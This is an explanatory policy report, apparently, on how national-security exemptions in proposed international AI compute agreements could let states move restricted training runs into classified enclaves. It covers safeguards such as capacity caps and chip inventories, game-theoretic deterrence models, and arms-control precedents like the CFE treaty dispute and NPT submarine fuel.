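# Moving restricted AI training into classified government compute when civilian chips are monitored

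## What the exemption is and how it could be used

Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the largest AI training runs. Most of the drafts depend on monitoring the specialised chips used for training. Military and intelligence data centres also contain such chips, but governments do not open these sites to foreigners. A state negotiating an agreement would therefore probably ask to exempt its classified computing, much as some AI laws already exempt national security. The exempt chips could do the same training as the monitored ones, so a government could halt a forbidden run at a company's data centre, where inspectors would notice it, and continue it unnoticed at an intelligence site.

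No agreement of this kind is in force as of December 2026. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett judged world leaders unlikely to accept intrusive verification at that time. Negotiators could still draft the exemption well or badly, and no one can exploit it yet.

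### Training runs and the chips behind them

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. These are set during training, when a computer runs text or other data through the model, measures how far off the predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then shape the model's behaviour in a shorter stage called fine-tuning. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer questions, write code or sort satellite photographs. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) use the same three phases in *Verification for International AI Governance*, but treat the division as approximate because newer "reasoning" models do more of their computing during inference.

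The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to forbid new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require approval and monitoring above 10²². That limit is strict enough to rule out a new run the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which the paper estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds prohibitions starting as high as 10²⁷. A restricted training run is one that the agreement forbids, or allows only if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring, wherever negotiators set the thresholds.

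One Nvidia H100, the field's standard reference chip, would need decades to perform 10²⁴ operations, so developers divide the work among many chips. Barnett puts the number for a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, at 10,000 or 100,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months. The chips have to exchange partial results constantly, so developers normally put them in one building with very fast links. Distributed training, which spreads one model's training over several separate sites, is making this less necessary.

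Barnett notes that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. This is why drafters focus on training, and why a single successful violation would matter so much. The weights are an ordinary computer file, and nobody has a way to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

Chips are the easiest input to an AI model to monitor because they are expensive physical objects that use a lot of power and come from very few factories, whereas data and algorithms can be copied for free. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Compute monitoring means checking where AI chips are and what they are used for. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.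 (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, a unit used to add up different kinds of chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored chips.

Cheaper methods may eventually replace some of that access. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden inside a declared inference workload. In ordinary training, the chips work through regular steps in sync, and a statistical detector can find that rhythm in the power readings. The best concealment the researchers found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. This is encouraging for monitored sites, but the method needs a meter at the site, and an exemption would normally keep out the meter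 along with the inspectors.

### Why states would ask for it

An inspector in a hall where an intelligence agency processes intercepted phone calls could find the intercepts in the chips' memory, along with clues to their source. In another hall, the software might reveal which targets an air force is looking for or what a weapons laboratory is simulating. A careful visitor could also learn how to get in later by observing the doors, cabling and guard routines.

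The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes resistance to verification as most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could leak other strategic information. Harack and colleagues explain that a military that regards its chips as a crucial part of its power will not want an adversary to know where they all are, and that a list of locations would help someone plan a cyber attack or a missile strike. A state may also be bluffing about its strength, and an honest count would expose the bluff. Their historical example is Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he was concerned that they would disclose how his security apparatus worked and that foreign powers would use the knowledge against him. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of a violation, since states with nothing forbidden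 to hide have refused, or would refuse, for similar reasons.

The exemption might be unnecessary if a chip could prove that it followed the rules without revealing anything else, which is possible in principle. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields data while the chip works on it, provides part of this capability. But Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it would be foolhardy to rely on current versions against a determined effort by the United States or China, because their designers had commercial threats in mind. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hypothetical tamper-proof monitoring devices inside military data centres that have no connection to outside networks. Only a minimal statement of compliance would leave the building. The paper acknowledges that these devices could not provide information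 about data centres without them.

These devices are also years away. Ansari found that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. He cites an estimate that mechanisms built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. States signing an agreement in the next few years would have to choose between allowing human inspectors into classified halls and accepting some form of exemption, and the exemption seems more likely.

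Negotiators might even welcome the exemption. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that verification has to withstand determined cheating especially where military AI systems have no exemption. Leaving out the most secretive sites makes the rest of the system easier to build and an agreement easier to sign, but it also leaves a known gap open to the organisations best equipped to use it.

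### Three routes into an enclave

An agreement could apply its training limit everywhere but waive ordinary monitoring at classified sites. This is more defensible than exempting those sites from the limit, which would permit giant training runs there and leave the limit with little effect. An exempt enclave is a military or intelligence computing site covered by such a waiver. The other parties know that it exists and have agreed not to look inside. A state could misuse an enclave in three ways, which differ mainly in where the chips come from.

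The simplest way to use the exemption for restricted training is to train on chips that the state has openly declared as exempt. Suppose an enclave holds 20,000 chips for analysing imagery, and one month its operators load a training job instead. Even a perfect inventory check would find nothing wrong, because every chip is still in place. The safeguard that fits this case is a capacity cap, an agreed limit on the computing capacity held in one enclave or in all of a state's enclaves together. A cap limits the largest run the chips could finish in a given time, so it works without any knowledge of what they are doing. It has to cover the enclaves jointly as well as singly, because a large run could be split between them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that distributed training could let several groups of around 5,000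 chips carry out a large run together, and this applies to classified sites as well as civilian ones. The hard part is choosing the limit, since an enclave with enough chips for a military's legitimate inference may also have enough for a restricted run.

A state could divert chips from monitoring by trucking them from a commercial data centre to an enclave, sending a new shipment to the army instead of the company that ordered it, or taking over a hall in a monitored building and declaring it classified. The useful safeguard against diversion is a declared inventory, a list of the chips at a site that the state gives to the other parties or to an inspectorate. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that needs no new technology. States report their data centres and keep a register of the chips in them, inspectors check that a random sample is present, and cameras and perimeter controls guard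 against removals between visits. Inspectors can then detect missing chips at the monitored site, where they already have access, without entering the enclave.

A state could also divert chips openly. If the agreement lets it designate new enclaves whenever it likes, the government can announce the transfer, cite military need and stay within the rules until the prohibited training run begins. An inventory would record the transfer, but only a cap that counts the transferred chips would prevent it.

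Overstocking means keeping more chips in the enclave than the state has declared. The extra chips would never have been monitored. Barnett expects that states which see a prohibition coming might stockpile chips in advance, and smuggled chips leave few formal records. A cap would fail in this case because the declared inventory would be false, and the other parties would be comparing the cap with that false number. They would need another check. One possible check is chip accounting, which tests whether the number of chips made and imported equals the number declared, exported and destroyed. Another is a signature, meaning an observable trace, such as power use or purchases, that is more likely if restricted training has moved into an enclave than if it has not. For sensitive sites that inspectors cannot enter, Barnett suggests satellite imagery, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain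 paper trails.

Chip accounting is not yet precise enough to reveal an overstocked enclave on its own. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from figures by the research group Epoch AI, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder but still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, ten times the larger of Barnett's figures for a frontier training run. The gap should matter less for chips made after an agreement begins, because inspectors could follow those from the factory. For chips already in circulation, the number unaccounted for could be many times the number in an overstocked enclave.

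### How an undeclared site differs

An undeclared site is a computing site whose existence a state hides. As with an enclave, outsiders cannot see what its chips are doing, and discussions of secret military AI projects easily confuse the two. Inspectors have to find an undeclared site, whereas an enclave's address is already on a list and their task is to judge what goes on there.

Most existing research on evasion is about finding hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because cooling equipment on that scale looks odd on a small building. Below that size detection gets much harder, and if the owner is actively hiding the site, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence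 agencies may do better. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or visual surveillance would reveal a data centre on the sea floor. This research is little help with an enclave, because its location is already known.

The enclave also fits awkwardly into Koopmanschap and Barten's framework, which starts from the principle that any capacity large enough for a violation must be under control. The framework divides enforcement into preventing violations on monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden capacity. An enclave can be large enough for a violation and openly known, yet the agreement exempts it from control. Better detection would not close this gap because the agreement itself creates it.

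Caps and inventories don't work at an undeclared site, because the state has declared nothing there to cap or count. Such a site has to be found through chip accounting and intelligence work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that illicitly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, would cost roughly $441 million under the limits drafted by Scher and colleagues, and recommends financial and procurement intelligence for that reason. A front company that spends that much on chips is likely to attract suspicion. A defence ministry may not, because guards, new power lines and secret purchases are normal at a military site. But an observer who knows where the enclave is can watch it for years and compare its power lines and cooling plant with what was there before. Overstocking combines the problems of declared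 and undeclared sites, because it puts undeclared chips inside a declared building.

### What kinds of evidence there are

No state has signed such an agreement, so evidence about whether states would shift forbidden training into an exempt site is indirect. Arguments about incentives can show that cheating would pay under stated assumptions, but not how often governments are in that position. Arms control offers examples of real inspections and real evasion, but they involve objects that do not change purpose with new software. Scher and colleagues say of their own draft that precedent demonstrates feasibility but does not guarantee effectiveness. Calculations of how many chips could finish a given run depend on uncertain inputs. For example, estimates of the yearly fall in the computing needed for a given level of capability range from threefold to sixtyfold. The designs for monitoring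 devices and inspections are mostly untested. Baker and colleagues report that many of the technologies they describe do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them, so a design can show that a check is conceivable but is little evidence of how it would hold up against a capable state. Public contracts, budgets and laws are the firmest evidence, but they cover only what governments choose to publish about classified computing, so a data centre could exist without appearing in them.

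## Theory: when a state gains by moving training into exempt compute

Suppose a government has agreed to stop large training runs but secretly wants to continue one. If nobody monitored any chips, it would probably use a commercial data centre, which already has the power supply and the engineers. Monitoring civilian chips raises the risk of exposure there but leaves it about the same at an exempt enclave. The enclave may be cramped and inconvenient, but that difference in risk makes it the better place to cheat. States have exploited similar exemptions before, as when the Soviet Union reassigned army divisions to its navy in 1990 to keep their weapons out of a treaty on conventional forces.

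### A simple deterrence condition

A small formula shows how the parts of this decision fit together. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Let G be what the state gains if it completes the run undetected, L what it loses if other states catch it, C the cost of moving the work into the enclave, and d the probability of detection. Complying counts as zero. The shift pays when

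(1 − d)G − dL − C > 0

The first term is the gain, G, multiplied by the chance that the shift goes undetected, and the second is the penalty, L, multiplied by the chance of detection, d. The state is worse off making the shift once d exceeds (G − C)/(G + L). With G = 10, L = 20 and C = 1, this threshold is 9/30, or 30%, so the other parties can deter the shift without being close to certain of detecting it.

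With the same numbers, monitoring pushes a secret run into the enclave. Suppose the chance of detection is 10% everywhere before the agreement's inspectors arrive. A secret run is then worth 7 at a commercial data centre, which involves no moving cost, and 6 in the enclave, so the government has no reason to move. If inspectors raise the chance of detection at the data centre to 90%, a run there is worth −17, while a run in the enclave is still worth 6. The government now gains by moving, and monitoring has reduced its payoff only by the moving cost, from 7 to 6.

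The threshold depends heavily on how valuable the resulting AI system would be. Some strategists think a sufficiently advanced system could give its owner lasting dominance over everyone else.

| Case | G | L | C | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 20 | 1 | 30% |
| Prize ten times larger | 100 | 20 | 1 | 82.5% |
| Prize a hundred times larger | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 98% |
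| Prize ten times larger, much heavier penalty | 100 | 230 | 1 | 30% |
| Starting example, costlier secret project | 10 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Prize ten times larger, costlier secret project | 100 | 20 | 4 | 80% |

The formula also assumes that inspectors detect the run early enough to deny the state its prize, G. If they find out after the run has finished and the weights have been copied, the state keeps G and incurs the penalty L. The threshold becomes (G − C)/L, which is 45% in the starting example. With a prize of 100 and a penalty of 20, even certain detection would not deter the state. Daley (2026) makes the same point in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, arguing that finding a prohibited run after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning.

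A fuller model gives a similar threshold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a game in which a leading state and a following state both pause AI development and either may secretly resume. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, an undetected breakout is worth 0.7 more than complying and a detected one is worth 1.5 less, so breaking out becomes unattractive on average once the chance of detection exceeds about 32%. At that threshold a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that misjudged the odds and attempted one would probably succeed. Gan's formula implies that cutting the success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

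States keep acquiring chips during Gan's pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. A follower that starts when the pause begins needs 12 months to reach the paused leader, but one that starts a year later needs 8.6 months, and two years later 5.7. This leaves inspectors less time to find a breakout. After about 19 months, in the main example, the monitoring needed to deter one costs more than either state gains from the agreement. That example assumes two fairly unequal states. If the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months when the pause begins, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An exemption keeps monitoring low, so it would become more dangerous each year unless the agreement also stopped the enclave from growing.

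### Shifting because the rival might

A state that does not seek dominance might still move training into an enclave because it cannot see what its rival is doing in its own. Suppose its leaders see a 50% chance that the rival is already training in secret, and put the harm from falling behind at 10. Training in secret themselves would avert an expected loss of 5, which raises G from 10 to 15 and the detection threshold from 30% to 40%. The rival's leaders can reason the same way, and if they learn of the first state's preparations, they will also raise their estimate of the chance that it is training in secret. Gan finds that even where monitoring is good enough to support cooperation, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone.

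How much this fear matters depends on what the two states want. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically important field. They describe four possible worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, both states fear catastrophe enough to pause.
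- In Trust, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each is afraid of pausing while the other races.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In Preemption, both race, usually because they are almost level and neither will risk losing.

An unmonitored enclave would do little harm in Safe Harmony. It would do the most damage in Trust, where each government would stop if it could see that the other had. In Subversion, the main concern is the laggard's enclaves. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is stable under fewer conditions when the winner's advantage is larger, which agrees with the table above.

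Fear of a secret project could also lead to an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines games in which a state close to a decisive AI advantage tries to convince its rival that it won't use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. If the rival doesn't believe this, it may start a preventive conflict. An enclave that suddenly doubled in size could therefore provoke an attack even if its operators were only analysing photographs.

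### Transparency against security

States could address this fear by letting each other inspect their enclaves, but they often refuse such inspections, for reasons Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state might arm secretly and another might monitor it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, which is the condition on d again. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

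If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman call this result "remarkably counterintuitive". An agreement fails when the least monitoring that would deter cheating is more than the host can safely allow. In the starting example, inspectors need a 30% chance of detecting cheating. If the access they need for that would also expose the host's intelligence sources, the host will refuse. Inspectors would need far more access if the prize for cheating were decisive.

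Enclaves do badly on both requirements. Coe and Vaynman expect more monitoring to be needed when a state can cheat quickly or gain a lot by cheating, and inspections to be more dangerous when the site holds other secrets. Their evidence comes from arms rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In one of their cases, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because the office that concealed his weapons programmes also guarded him. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars in part because inspectors would have discovered how far its stocks of war material had run down. The great powers did agree to limit large warships in those years, since spies could count ships under construction without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman chose and interpreted these cases themselves, and each had other political causes, but the pattern is plausible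 and fits the reasons for secrecy that governments recorded at the time.

A state could ease the conflict by keeping fewer secrets near the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, where inspections and chip tracking would be much harder. A military could then run its less sensitive AI work in a separate building and open that building to inspectors. Separation would be less useful for an intelligence agency whose most sensitive secret is the data on the chips.

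### Telling restricted training from permitted work

Arms control agreements have been easier to reach for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute much of the difference to two properties of technologies with both military and civilian uses. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers build it, where they deploy it, and how fast an owner can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses are hard to distinguish, and the same access reveals more secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

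| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range ballistic missiles | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Possible with restricted inspections or spying: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, space systems |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies and found that agreements failed for almost all of those in the dead zone. By contrast, states have accepted close inspection of civilian nuclear plants because it reveals little about their armed forces. Inspectors need this access because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also produce material for bombs.

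All of the work inside an enclave may be military, so the important distinction there is between restricted training and permitted work. The two are hard to tell apart, because switching the chips from one to the other takes only new software. The same chips may also serve intelligence analysis one day and weapons research the next. On this reading, the use of exempt chips belongs in the dead zone, where Vaynman and Volpe place AI. They expect any signs of military use to lie deep in the software and states to refuse access to it.

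Vaynman and Volpe are too pessimistic about the chips themselves. Thousands of chips are hard to disguise, so Daley places advanced AI computing between fixed missiles, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, which is hard to separate from ordinary industry. An agreement on how much capacity an enclave holds therefore has better prospects than one on how the enclave uses it. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour rather than capabilities, but they acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That is a serious drawback for AI training, because the damage includes a finished model that a state can copy and hide.

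### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that using better technology to solve one verification problem in AI can make another worse. The essay considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare training runs above a certain size. Both would supply data about their chips, and analysts would use AI to look for undeclared runs. The same analysis could extract other information. Analysts might learn how reliable a country's computing is from reports on chip availability, and they could estimate how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of summaries. A government also has to consider what better systems might infer from the stored data years later.

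A government worried about this will supply less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement can cite that uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and makes the first government worry even more about spying. A technically better monitor can therefore reduce the number of agreements that both sides would accept. It could also lead a host to demand a larger exemption, so that the monitor can reach less of its data.

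Daley's historical example is the 1963 attempt to ban nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on underground tests needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Other disagreements also stood in the way, but the outcome resembles an enclave exemption because negotiators left out the tests that were hardest to verify, and those tests could continue.

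The argument shows only that the problems could reinforce one another. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the host can check exactly what leaves the building, a property he calls "filterability". If engineers could keep leaks small, each improvement in detection would do the host little harm and the cycle might die out. Daley regards it as conjecture that anyone could achieve this against a determined state. The essay also considers only a world in which neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A leading state that expected a decisive advantage would have no reason to accept monitoring.

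### Would leaders want to cheat?

Everything so far assumes that a secret run would benefit the state if it succeeded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers drafted the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, doubts that leaders who signed it would believe this. A government that believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept invasive checks and punish violators severely, using anything from sanctions to destroying data centres. In the formula, this fear would raise both d and L, and could make G negative. Roussel and colleagues assign racing a 15% risk of catastrophe. On the scale of the starting example, a leader who rated the harm from a catastrophe above 60 would reject a secret run carrying that risk, even with no chance of exposure.

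But fear may lead governments to agree on a lower limit without removing the gain from breaking it. They would set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, so a run slightly above it might be both useful and fairly safe. Suppose a small breach is worth 5 and has a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. A leader would reject it on grounds of danger alone only if they rated the harm from a catastrophe above 800. Roussel and colleagues' model cannot capture this temptation because it lets states choose only between a complete pause and a full race. This argument is strong for small breaches but weaker for an attempt at superintelligence itself. The formula also leaves out that some governments keep promises they would gain by breaking.

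A government may also need more conviction to keep an agreement than to sign it if it could break the agreement in secret. A commenter made this argument in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence. The commenter imagined that both governments had an extremely efficient method for building superintelligence and could use it without the other knowing, and argued that refusing to use it would then take a much stronger belief in the danger than making the deal.

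Fear of catastrophe can weaken the penalty for a breakout. In Gan's main game, the penalty is that the other state resumes development and the race begins again. When Gan sets the risk of catastrophe in a race at 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than respond, so its threat to resume development isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would punish violators by other means. Sanctions would avoid restarting the race, but a threat to destroy the chips would be much less convincing if they were inside a nuclear power's intelligence headquarters.

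Secrecy itself also raises C or reduces G. A state cannot openly sell access to a model it is not supposed to have, so it gives up the commercial revenue that helps pay for the largest civilian runs. It would also have to persuade skilled researchers to work in secret and explain where they had gone, which would be difficult. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and guesses that losing the best 500 would slow algorithmic progress to about a third of its current rate. Staffing is less of an obstacle for a state that only wants to finish a run its companies have already designed, and it will become less of one as AI systems do more of the research.

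A secret project also loses outside safety checks. Gan examines an agreement under which both states carry out the same safety research and a cheater loses the benefit. In the example, this term reduces the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and keeps the agreement worthwhile for 25.5 months instead of 18.9, without revealing anything about classified sites. In the table of thresholds, raising the cost C from 1 to 4 lowers the required detection from 30% to 20% when the prize is 10, but only from 82.5% to 80% when it is 100. Lost talent and revenue may therefore be enough to discourage a government seeking a modest advantage, but would hardly matter to one that expected to win everything.

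### The exemption as the price of agreement

Even if some states would misuse an exemption, the alternative may be no agreement. Coe and Vaynman make this argument about the nuclear deal with Iran. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives of the kind used in nuclear weapons. Critics objected to this gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have found a deal that covered the bases too dangerous to sign, since inspectors there could have gathered information for future air strikes. They add that imperfect monitoring may still be enough.

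Gan's payoffs allow a rough estimate of how much cheating a state could tolerate before it preferred no agreement. Each state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race, and 0.6 from pausing while its rival advances. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, a state would prefer an agreement with a gap to a race unless it thought the chance of being cheated was above 79%. This threshold depends on the 0.6 figure. If pausing while the rival advanced were worth −10, because the rival's lead would be decisive, the threshold would fall to 12%.

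The harm an exemption can do depends on how far ahead a cheater could get by using it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reaches a similar conclusion using a simple model of agreements in general, in which the most stable version is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning the race. Verification helps because the other side can respond as soon as it detects the breach. An exempt enclave delays that response, so drafters who accept one have more reason to keep it small.

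### What nobody has measured

No one can use the formula to predict whether a particular state would cheat, because no one knows the real values of G, L and d. G depends on how much a more capable AI model would add to a country's power, and on whether a lead would last. Gan writes that "no evidence guides" the two values in the formal model that represent survival and strategic control, and chooses them for illustration. L depends on how other governments would react to a violation that has never occurred. They have reason to threaten a severe response beforehand, but may hesitate to carry it out. Each state must also estimate these values for its rival, which has reason to misrepresent them.

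Estimates of d are not much better. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Neither figure gives the chance of noticing that a known enclave has begun a forbidden run.

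States could at least test that chance before signing an agreement. Daley recommends joint exercises to measure what monitoring systems detect, how much information they leak and how quickly they give warning. Scientists similarly spent two decades developing and trying out methods for monitoring nuclear tests, which later became part of the verification system for a comprehensive ban. An exercise for AI could use a mock enclave whose operators switch to a training run on a date the observers don't know.

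## Precedents: military exemptions in nuclear and conventional arms control

Nobody has yet run such an exercise for AI, but governments have argued over military exemptions in other treaties for more than fifty years. Four of those exemptions have left a useful public record. They concern Soviet army divisions, submarine fuel, American nuclear weapons sites and suspected chemical weapons plants. These cases show how a state can exploit loose drafting and what the other parties can do afterwards, but four are too few to show how often states cheat.

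### The Soviet divisions that joined the navy

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the heavy weapons that an army would need for a surprise attack. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. Neither alliance could keep more than 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. States had 40 months to destroy or convert the excess. They gave each other detailed lists of their units and equipment, and inspectors could visit the listed sites.

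The limits did not apply east of the Urals or to ships and internal security forces. Soviet commanders had been moving equipment east well before the signing, which broke no rule because the treaty did not yet exist. In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the treaty area, and in November 1990 it declared 20,694. Its artillery fell from 42,400 pieces to 13,828 over the same period. Soviet diplomats said the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and sent another 8,000 to Asian divisions or to depots beyond the Urals.

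The transfers still caused alarm. American officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures were short by 20,000 to 40,000 items. The suspicion faded when they compared the figures with an October letter from the Soviet foreign minister that listed the transfers. By January 1991 US intelligence put the discrepancy at 2,000 to 3,000 items. A government that moved chips into classified sites during negotiations on AI would probably arouse similar suspicion, and a record made at the time of the move would help it respond.

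The dispute that nearly ended the treaty was about a change of ownership. The Soviet high command had transferred three motor rifle divisions from the army to the naval infantry and a new coastal defence force. Soviet negotiators argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces, so it did not cover these divisions' tanks. They made similar claims for armoured vehicles in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which guarded nuclear missiles, and for civil defence units. A US government commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, puts the uncounted equipment at more than 6,000 items at first. The Soviet Union then accepted that some of it counted, which left almost 5,500, nearly all of it in three forces:

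| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,426 | 1,080 |

Putting a unit in the navy also made it harder to inspect. According to a congressional report, *Inspections and Verification*, each state had to accept a quota of inspections in the first 120 days, equal to 20% of its inspectable units and sites. Naval and coastal units did not raise this quota, and a state could refuse inspections of them. In October 1990 a Soviet ambassador told other diplomats to expect 1,600 inspectable units and sites. The November list had fewer than 1,000, mostly because units had given up their equipment, and the opening quota fell from about 320 inspections to under 200. If an AI agreement based its inspection quota on the number of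 monitored data centres, each data centre that a state turned into an enclave would similarly reduce the number of inspections at the others.

The other signatories could detect the transfer without spies, by comparing the Soviet Union's own lists with earlier figures from the negotiations. All 21 rejected the Soviet reading of the treaty. The Soviet defence minister refused to give way in December 1990, and his government repeated the claim in the corrected data it supplied in February 1991. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, then announced that the President would not send the treaty to the Senate. In May, Mikhail Gorbachev sent the chief of his general staff to Washington with orders, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, not to come home until he had solved the problem.

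The two sides settled the dispute on 14 June 1991. The Soviet Union made a legally binding statement, separate from the treaty, and the other signatories accepted it. Neither side had to give up its reading of the text. The statement had four main terms:

- The naval infantry and coastal defence forces could keep their equipment, but no more than they had held on the day of signature.
- The Soviet Union would make up for that equipment by removing 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, on top of the reductions it already owed.
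- Other states could request challenge inspections of the naval and coastal units, and would receive the same detailed data about them as about army units.
- All land-based equipment of the limited types would count "irrespective of assignment", unless a text specifically exempted it.

The US commentary describes the last of these as in many ways the most important. It required a state to find a written exemption, whereas the Soviet Union had relied on a gap in the wording. The second term meant the Soviet Union no longer gained from the transfer, because for every tank in a coastal division it now had to give up a tank somewhere else. The Strategic Rocket Forces kept an exemption for their 1,701 vehicles, but they could hold only armoured personnel carriers, which suited guard duty, and no tanks or artillery. An AI agreement could copy this by limiting the type of chip in an enclave as well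 as the number.

Some of the terms were weaker than they looked. The Soviet Union could meet half of the extra cuts by withdrawing equipment beyond the Urals and destroying an equal number of items there. The other states had no right to inspect that destruction and would have to watch it by satellite. The Soviet Union could convert 753 of the armoured vehicles to a type the treaty did not limit just by removing the seats along one side and welding in ammunition racks. It also promised that by the end of 1995 it would destroy or convert 14,500 items already east of the Urals, but this promise was only political. Moscow was still agreeing to honour it in 1996, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE*.

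The timing of the dispute probably helped the other signatories, who had not yet ratified the treaty and could withhold the ratification Gorbachev wanted. They would have had much less leverage if the transfer had come ten years later, after they had destroyed their own tanks. When Russia suspended its participation in 2007, other states' objections did not bring it back, and it withdrew in 2023. Parties to an AI agreement would have similarly little leverage if a state began to reclassify its data centres several years after signing.

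### Submarine fuel

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those members accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Their safeguards agreements are modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

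The treaty bans nuclear weapons but allows other military uses of nuclear material, mainly as fuel for submarines. Inspectors can't follow fuel around a submarine on patrol, and navies keep their reactor designs secret. Paragraph 14 of the template therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, on these conditions:

- The state tells the agency about the activity and makes clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes.
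- It also makes clear that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons while safeguards are suspended.
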